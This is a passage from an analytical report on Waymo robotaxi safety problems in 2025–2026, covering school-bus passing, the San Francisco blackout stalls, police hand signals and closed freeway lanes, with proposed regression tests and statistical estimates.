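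This was a regression, since the courtesy feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo responded by changing the priorities so that clearing the way no longer outranks waiting for a school bus. That design is sound because it doesn't depend on a correct prediction, although the car must still recognise the signals.

### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

| Date in 2025 | Event |
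|---|---|
| September 22 | First known case of the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in illegal passes and find the cause |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee approves an update outside the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the update across the affected fleet |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

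Waymo says it found the September 22 event through its own field monitoring, but the first cars did not get the update until 44 days after the event. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and reports no collisions.

The Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. At least seven of the 19 are not among Waymo's 12 citations, so they either had another cause or had not led to a citation.

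Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether the behaviour was new or had been there all along. It probably existed already and then became more common. Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that the rate was above zero before. The recall explains only the increase, not why the cars were passing buses in the first place.

Five of Austin's violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The district's videos of the 19 violations end on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the update until November 17. Waymo had therefore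 reassured the district before it finished updating the cars.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall 11 days later but would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

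Stopping the cars for more than eight hours a day would have been costly, but Waymo had cheaper options. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars and using bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. On the same day as the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive.

### After the update

On December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, one of its cars passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. This showed that Waymo's programming changes had not fixed the problem, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

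Early that month, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. After the test, the district recorded another two or three violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Four hours is too short to find a rare failure. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the recorded violations would fit a failure rate of about one in 1,000 encounters or lower. If each trial takes two minutes, two cars can complete 240 trials in four hours. At one failure per 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 21%. An empty car park also has no turn lanes or impatient drivers.

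Education Week (2026) reported that on December 19, a Waymo drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the count had reached 24, including five violations in the roughly six weeks of school after the update. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected nine, with about a 12% chance of five or fewer. The update may have helped, but these numbers aren't enough to show that it did.

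Waymo claimed that after the update its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. In early 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that they had done perhaps ten times worse. Drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year across the country. In Austin, where all 519 buses carry cameras, the district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's cars accounted for 1.5 a week, or about 0.8% of them. To match the average driver, they would have to make up about 0.8% of the traffic that meets those buses, or about one car in 130. That share seems high for a robotaxi service in a large city, so Koopman is probably right that Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers, though not necessarily ten times worse.

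### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The violation of January 12, 2026, had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a westbound bus stopped at the kerb at about 7:55 a.m. with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street had two lanes in each direction and a turn lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

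Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it followed, and no one was hit.

The software acted correctly until it received the agent's answer. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't describe what the agent could see. The lights may have been hard to see on the video, or the agent may have concluded from the passing cars that the bus was not loading. The car then followed the agent's answer, although its own cameras could have shown that the answer was wrong.

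A car can combine an answer with its own evidence instead of simply obeying it. Suppose its sensors make it 99% likely that the signals are on, and remote assistants answer this question correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the signals are on after a "No" is

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 50%

A car that requests help is probably less certain than that. If it starts at 90%, the chance after a "No" is still about 8%. That is too high a risk for passing a school bus with children aboard when waiting usually takes a minute or so. A better rule would let the car drive on only after it detects the lights going off and the arm folding in, or after a second agent has checked the video.

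Koopman, among others, has argued that a car should request help from a person when it meets something it can't handle. The Austin case shows that designers have to account for that person's error rate too, though it doesn't refute the argument. Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars request it at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

Two days later the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating the January 12 case and similar ones in Austin, and plans to issue safety recommendations.

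### What "a majority" means

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

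The update may have reduced the weekly rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the update and 30 after, for example, 60% would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. If NHTSA's count stops in January 2026, however, most of the incidents happened in only about six weeks of school, and the rate rose. The agency has kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

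Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period contains about 20 weeks of school. At the previous winter's rate, the Austin district would have recorded about 17 violations in that time, so zero is very unlikely to be luck if the cameras were still running.

The statement is much weaker evidence for other cities. Reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car, as Koopman points out, and a violation that nobody films doesn't lead to a citation. Waymo's monitoring found the first violation in the company's chronology of the fault, and no police force cited it. The company could settle the matter by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met each month and how many they passed.

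### Tests to repeat before every release

The collision tests that Waymo described in 2022 would not catch a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. A suitable test has to check that the car waits until the bus's lights are off and its arm is in, then drives on promptly to avoid blocking traffic.

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers repeat on every new release. The incidents in Austin and Atlanta suggest which conditions a regression suite for school buses should vary.

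| Factor | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bus | Ahead in the car's lane, in an oncoming lane, across a side street, partly across a driveway | The Atlanta car approached from the right side of the bus |
| Road layout | One lane each way, two lanes each way, two lanes each way with a turn lane | On January 12, two lanes lay between the car and the bus |
| Other drivers | All wait, cars pass the bus, a car overtakes the robotaxi, a city bus waits behind the robotaxi | Five other drivers passed the bus on January 12, and a waiting city bus could trigger the courtesy feature |
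| Length of the stop | 5, 20, 60 or 180 seconds | The bus on December 1 had been signalling for nearly a minute |
| Remote assistance | Not asked, right answer, wrong answer | The agent on January 12 gave a wrong answer |

Testers can easily overlook the length of the stop, because they may end a run once the car has stopped. Suppose the software checks ten times a second whether it is blocking a priority vehicle, and one check in 5,000 gives a false alarm that sends the car past the bus. The car would then fail in about 1% of five-second stops, which have 50 checks, and 11% of one-minute stops, which have 600. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figures would differ, but a longer stop still gives the software more chances to fail.

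The table produces 576 combinations, few enough to run them all. One pass takes less than 11 hours of simulated time, which a company can divide among many computers. Six passes with small variations make 3,456 runs. If the car fails in none of them, its failure rate across the suite is below about one in 1,150, with 95% confidence. A rate just under that limit would still allow several violations a week at thousands of encounters a week, so street monitoring has to continue.

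The simulated bus also has to resemble a real one closely enough to cause the same wrong predictions. Otherwise, a faulty release will pass every run. The session in the Austin car park could have helped by providing recordings of seven buses' lights and stop arms.

Waymo may already have such a suite. In its recall report, Waymo states only that the November update followed "successful validation". It gives no scenarios, number of runs or pass mark, and it left the space for the cause blank. It is also unclear whether Waymo ran any school-bus test on the August release. If it didn't, engineers needed to write one. If it did and the release passed, the test was too short or too narrow, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped.

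In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for all relevant tests and their results, every related design change since March 2020, and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. It also asked when the software or a remote assistant may decide that a car can pass a stopped bus. Waymo's answers were due on January 20, 2026, eight days after the agent in Michigan answered "No", and they do not appear to be public.

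## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking while they waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could cross. The answers came too late. About three weeks later, remote assistance failed in a different way when an assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin.

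### From the fire to the suspension

The fire started shortly after 1 p.m. at a Mission Street substation owned by the electricity company PG&E, according to KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025). Some districts had already been without power since about 9:40 a.m., and SFist (2025) points out that the fire can't explain those outages.

The timeline below combines four accounts. PG&E (2025) published the times of the outage, and Waymo (2026) described its operations in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, and Lightsource reports complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency phone line.

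| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins | PG&E |
| About 2:30 p.m. | A caller reports a stalled Waymo at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard | Lightsource |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers | PG&E |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
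| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |
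| Just after 10 p.m. | The last of 20 complaints since 4:30 p.m. reaches 311 | Lightsource |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, remembers problems with them "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The complaint at 2:30 p.m. shows that at least one car had stalled by then, though it could have stalled for a reason unrelated to the power cut. Waymo hasn't published hourly counts of the stops, which would show which account is right.

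Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended service nine minutes after the mayor's first text, but it is unclear whether the text prompted the decision. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it hadn't cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It also said PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

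Suspending the service stopped new rides, but the cars still had to get off the streets. Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing Waymos before service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Photographs from the evening of the power cut can exaggerate the problem, because some show cars that had pulled over on Waymo's instructions, as Gizmodo points out.

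### What the figures count

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that Saturday |
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in that area and period |
| 62 to 64 | Cars that people had to retrieve or move by hand |
| At least 3 | Cars that directly hindered an ambulance or fire crews |

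The number of crossings comes from *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the outage. At most 829 cars made the 1,593 stops, or about two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

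Dividing the stops by the crossings doesn't give a failure rate either. The state counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total also includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a counted stop.

According to Waymo's filing, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside teams or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, and that first responders moved a car in two cases. If the 62 don't include those two cases, the total is 64, and the share of stops after which the car drove on by itself is just under 96%. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so the number of retrievals isn't the number of blocked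 junctions.

The delays to emergency crews are the most serious and least documented part of the record. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At first the fire department couldn't confirm that the cars had blocked its firefighters. By February 2026 the city was citing three events that had directly affected the department, though SFMTA (2026), the city's transport agency, acknowledged that its records could not give a complete picture.

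On January 9, Waymo refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still wouldn't say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The effect on the city depends heavily on how long the stops lasted. They add up to 53 hours of standing cars if they averaged two minutes, and 531 hours if they averaged 20.

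### How careful cars formed a queue

Waymo had listed dark traffic signals among the situations its cars must handle, and the cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

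A hypothetical example shows why remote assistance can work well for years and then fail within minutes. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, a typical car waits only a few seconds for an assistant. At 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes. Even if requests then fall to 100 a minute, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

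A real queue would stop growing at some point, because a car that is waiting doesn't send new requests. If 829 cars each drive for four minutes between an answer and the next request, they send about 207 requests a minute at first. Once the assistants are fully occupied, they answer 140 a minute, so each car gets an answer every 829/140 = 5.9 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes and waits for 1.9. With twice as many cars and the same staff, each car gets an answer every 11.8 minutes and waits for 7.8 of them, about four times as long as before.

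The real requests probably came much more slowly than in these examples. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place between 3 and 6 p.m. and each had needed one answer, the cars would have sent only 39 requests a minute on average. Seventy assistants could have kept up if each answer took less than about 1 minute 48 seconds. So either the answers took longer, fewer assistants were available, the cars sent several requests per crossing, or the system handled the queue badly. Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor the response times.

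In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected that requests for assistance were poorly sorted and assigned, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears the second car in a line before the first, the second car can't move, and it may need a new answer by the time it reaches the junction.

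### Seventy assistants and a doubtful network

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, though KQED reports that the company employs 70 in total. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, or about 36 for each assistant on duty. Waymo hasn't said how many assistants were working on the evening of the power cut. Its director of product management told the hearing that their location had made no difference and that the company can add assistants when demand rises.

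CBS News also reports that the 5G network failed and that the cars lost contact with Waymo. The filing gives the backlog of requests as the cause and doesn't mention a network failure. A complete loss of contact seems inconsistent with a surge of requests reaching the assistants, but weak reception in parts of the city could have delayed requests or video and slowed each answer.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators caused the problem by requiring one. But that requirement doesn't explain why the cars had to wait in junctions. Waymo chose the confirmation checks itself and has since changed them.

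### A test for the whole fleet

Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed this failure, because the car would have stopped, sent its request, got an answer within half a minute and crossed. Testers could repeat this 10,000 times, one car at a time, and never have two requests in the queue.

An average also doesn't show whether cars fail together. Suppose each of 829 cars is stuck 1% of the time. If the causes are independent, about eight cars are stuck at any moment, and rarely more than 15. If one cause stops all the cars together, the average is still about eight, but all 829 are stuck at once for about seven hours a month.

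A suitable test would therefore simulate the fleet, the remote assistants and the city's traffic together. Its main factors could take these values:

| Factor | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area without power | One junction, one district, a third of the city, the whole city | The checks had worked in smaller outages |
| Waymo cars in the area | 400, 800, 1,600 | Waits can grow faster than the fleet |
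| Answers the assistants can give | 140, 35 or 10 a minute | Answers may take longer in chaotic traffic, and other cities need help too |
| Mobile network | Normal, delayed, lost | A power cut can also disable the network |
| Ways out | All open, main exits blocked, depots closed | Cars blocked one another, and Waymo's facilities lost power |

These values give 324 combinations. A simple queue model could run them all in minutes, and a traffic simulator could then model the worst ones in detail. The answer rates should come from a drill in which assistants handle recorded requests at several times the normal pace, because rates from a quiet day would make the result look too good.

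The pass mark should cover obstruction as well as collisions. For example, no car may stay stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes or block a fire station. A car that gets no answer needs a fallback to meet the time limit, such as pulling over after one minute. Testing that fallback on one car would again be misleading, because free kerb space may run out before the twentieth car pulls over.

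### Was it foreseeable?

Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. The company calls the outage a "novel challenge" and stresses its size and length. The city had told residents to stay at home, and police were directing traffic at some junctions.

Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and another law professor, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated vehicles. A federal advisory committee had recommended similar planning in late 2024. Smith also argues that a car might be level 3, not level 4, if it waits in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

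In a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, Koopman calls the blackout a "shot across the bow" and says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle the larger disaster of an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

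The substation's history supports the critics. A fire there on December 20, 2003, exactly 22 years earlier, cut power to more than 100,000 customers, according to a report published by the CPUC, the state utilities commission. In August 2023, the City & County of San Francisco also warned the commission about stopped driverless cars. Its presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), described unexpected stops by Cruise's cars that lasted from minutes to hours.

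Waymo could have estimated how large an outage its confirmation checks could handle, even though it couldn't have known the date or exact area of the next blackout. It knew how many cars it had, how often they requested confirmation and how fast its assistants answered, and it could have repeated the estimate as the fleet grew. By its own account, it began adapting the checks to its current scale only after the outage.

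### Fireworks and flat batteries

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on July 4, 2026, although the traffic lights had power. More than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymos stalled in the traffic afterwards, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge.

This failure had a different cause, but one that the cars also shared. A car in a traffic jam keeps using electricity for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts and the car has 10 kilowatt-hours left, its battery runs out after 3 hours and 20 minutes. Cars that have worked the same busy evening may have similar amounts of charge left, so several can fail within a short time, and each one makes the jam worse for the rest. Allowing cars to cross dark signals without confirmation would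 not prevent this. A fleet test for large events would also have to vary the cars' charge. One remedy would be to send cars away while they can still reach a charger.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor cited reports suggesting that manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. Working overrides matter more when the whole fleet fails than on an ordinary day, because moving the cars by hand is the last resort when remote assistants are overloaded.

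At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan on a single day in April 2026, which also suggests a shared cause, but the count alone doesn't show whether that cause was in the software, the network or remote assistance. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more remote assistants would help with a queue of requests for help, but not with a software fault that also disables the cars' connection.

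### What Waymo and the city changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there then no longer need to ask for confirmation at a dark signal, a Waymo manager told Wang (2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and trained its hotline staff, but at the hearing it didn't say how many staff it had added.

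Removing the requests is better than hiring enough people to answer them all, because it still works when the fleet doubles, but it also removes a safeguard. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. By the rule for miles without a failure, that puts the incident rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, with 95% confidence. But remote assistants had confirmed some of those crossings, so the record for cars crossing on their own is shorter. The new instruction also has to reach the cars before the mobile network fails, which is uncertain in an earthquake, and it doesn't seem to have been tested in another blackout of this size.

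The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so that its cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Waymo wouldn't commit to this at the hearing. San Francisco is also using a federal grant to develop emergency plans and communication procedures with a neighbouring county's transportation authority. A 2024 state law required operators to have a phone line by July 1, 2026, on which first responders reach a person within 30 seconds, whereas the longest wait during the blackout was more than 50 minutes.

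Progress since then has been uneven. San Francisco officials spoke of "backsliding" after earlier improvements, and the fire chief said Waymos were frequently blocking station exits, according to a summary by AI Directory. In November 2026, however, Waymo agreed with the mayor to pause service from Monday the 23rd, before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). This was five days after its cars had got stuck on the city's flooded streets.

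There is time to make such an agreement before a forecast storm, but not before a substation fire. Smith also told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from major events can only be a short-term solution. His examples were a janitor going home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician on the way to work.

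## Police hand signals and closed lanes in 2026

During the San Francisco power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A robotaxi has to obey an officer even if its map or the traffic lights indicate otherwise. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer but still crashed.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car website AutoSpies, summarises a collision described in Waymo's recall report 26E087. The car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also describes a car that followed an officer's directions and then lost sight of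 the officer.

### Remembering an instruction

The car had recognised the gesture, so better gesture recognition would not have prevented the crash. An instruction to stop lasts until an officer withdraws it, even after the raised palm is no longer visible. If software only checks, many times a second, whether an officer is signalling, it will drop the instruction when a passing bus blocks the car's view of the officer.

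The software therefore has to store the instruction separately from its current view of the officer. The instruction should lapse only when an event ends it, such as when an officer waves the car on, or when the officers have left and the traffic lights control traffic again. A timer is a poor substitute because the time an officer stays hidden varies widely. A 12-metre bus travelling at 5 metres per second hides a person for about 2.4 seconds, but a slow queue can hide the same person for half a minute.

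A robotaxi that loses sight of an officer has little reason to conclude that the officer's instruction has ended. Suppose an officer holds each line of traffic for 40 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. If a bus hides the officer for 3 seconds, the chance that the officer released the car in that time is 1 − e^(−3/40), or about 7%, so a car that drives on as soon as the officer disappears is wrong about 93% of the time.

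A clear intersection is also weak evidence that it is safe to proceed, because officers often stop traffic for something that drivers can't see. The stop arm on a school bus similarly stops traffic for children whom drivers may not see.

Waiting also has a drawback. The car may miss the officer's signal to go because a bus is blocking its view, and then it holds up everyone behind it. A remote assistant using the same cameras can't see past the bus either. But the view usually clears within seconds, so a short wait does little harm.

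Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer, or if a police detour leads onto a highway where the car isn't allowed. He expects companies to solve such problems one by one as they arise. Engineers could find many of them in advance, because an instruction has only a few parts that can go wrong: who gives it, whom it addresses, what it allows and when it ends. The May crash concerned when an instruction ends. As with school buses, testers have to keep the test running after the car stops. They should hide the simulated officer for different lengths of time and check that the car stays put.

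AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash. It also reports that Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, so the right response may still have been undecided long after the cars encountered the situation.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

Hand signals are one form of temporary traffic control. Waymo's cars also had trouble with other forms, the signs, cones and barriers that override a road's usual rules. The failures behind two of its 2026 recalls happened on freeways, but a coned-off lane on a dense street poses the same problem because the map still shows the lane as open.

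Waymo's report on recall 26E035, published by NHTSA, lists one entry into a closed construction zone on April 11 and five on April 19, all in Phoenix. The cars drove past ramp closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent lane where construction was under way. These 13 entries are a minimum, because Waymo's safety committee also considered "other events" that the report does not describe.

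A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such ride in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their car came to a construction zone with signs, lights and police in the distance. He said the car "sped up" and that police chased it. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

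Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different fixes. Suppose a planning program gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Staying close behind a braking truck adds 50 points and entering a closed lane adds 40, so the car goes through the cones. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 400 solves this, but only if the software has recognised that the lane is closed, because otherwise it doesn't apply the penalty.

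The first fault resembles the one in the school-bus recall, where the software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo hasn't said how many of the seven cars had each fault.

### What the June update changed

Waymo's report of June 17 promised only general improvements. The amended version of July 2, also published by NHTSA, lists four changes to the software:

- It recognises freeway construction zones better.
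- It gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car down when the car may be in a construction zone.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. It began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation by June 29.

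These changes are well suited to the recorded failures, but the last three help only if the car recognises that it is, or may be, in a construction zone. If the software fails to recognise an unfamiliar closure, all three could fail at once.

### Eleven more entries and a ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later count from recall 26E086. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It attributed the entries to unusual circumstances, but there were 11 in 40 days, or one every three or four days.

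California's DMV cited two incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These are probably the three entries of November 9. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the cars entered on separate occasions, which fits CBS News' account if they reached the same closure at different times that day.

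The other incident, which involved no cones, happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were making a traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while someone clears debris. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it.

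A fix for one situation can miss a variant of it, such as a traffic break. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can happen where there are no roadworks. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he could still see that overtaking was a bad idea, so he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

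The table combines the dates in the filings and in press reports of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars enter closed construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| May 8 | A Waymo collides at an intersection under police control |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on recall 26E035 |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the construction-zone update |
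| Mid-September to November 6 | Waymo installs the hand-signal update |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| November 9 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes three times |
| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| November 17 | The DMV announces the ban |
| November 19 | Waymo files recalls 26E086 and 26E087 |

Some published dates refer to different steps in the recall process. Hogan dates the November recalls to Friday the 20th, when Waymo announced them, a day after filing. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter for the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), is dated June 17 but gives June 12 as the date of Waymo's report. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* counts November as Waymo's second freeway pause, which leaves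 out the restrictions Waymo imposed in April after the Phoenix entries.

The ban came less than seven months after the state adopted the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states, but said it would continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of November 30, Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane defect.

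### Why the June remedy failed

The filings don't explain why cars with the June update still entered closed lanes. The software may have failed to recognise the closures, or it may have recognised them but given priority to something else. The filings also don't give the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate. The raw counts are similar, with 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The update could still have helped if the cars were driving many more freeway miles by the autumn, and Waymo did add freeway service in Austin in September.

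The timing of the entries may help explain them. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, but the first reported entry was on October 1, 98 days later. If the 11 entries had been independent and equally likely on each of the 138 days from June 25 to November 9, the chance that all would fall in the last 40 days would be about one in a million. Entries on the same night at the same closure aren't independent, but even if the 11 came from only four separate episodes, the chance would be 0.7%.

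Either something changed around the end of September, or the count leaves out earlier entries. A later software release could have undone part of the fix, in which case Waymo would need better tests before each release. Road crews could also have started using layouts that the cars had rarely encountered, in which case the software would need to handle more kinds of closure. Or the cars could have started driving more at night, when crews often close lanes. Waymo could narrow down the explanations by publishing the software version, location and layout for each entry.

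### Changing the software or shrinking the ODD

In 2026, Waymo both changed its software and shrank the ODD. Shrinking the ODD is faster. Waymo restricted freeway driving at its safety committee's meeting the day after the May 18 entries, and the software update started four weeks later. NHTSA records that the flood recall also began with a restriction.

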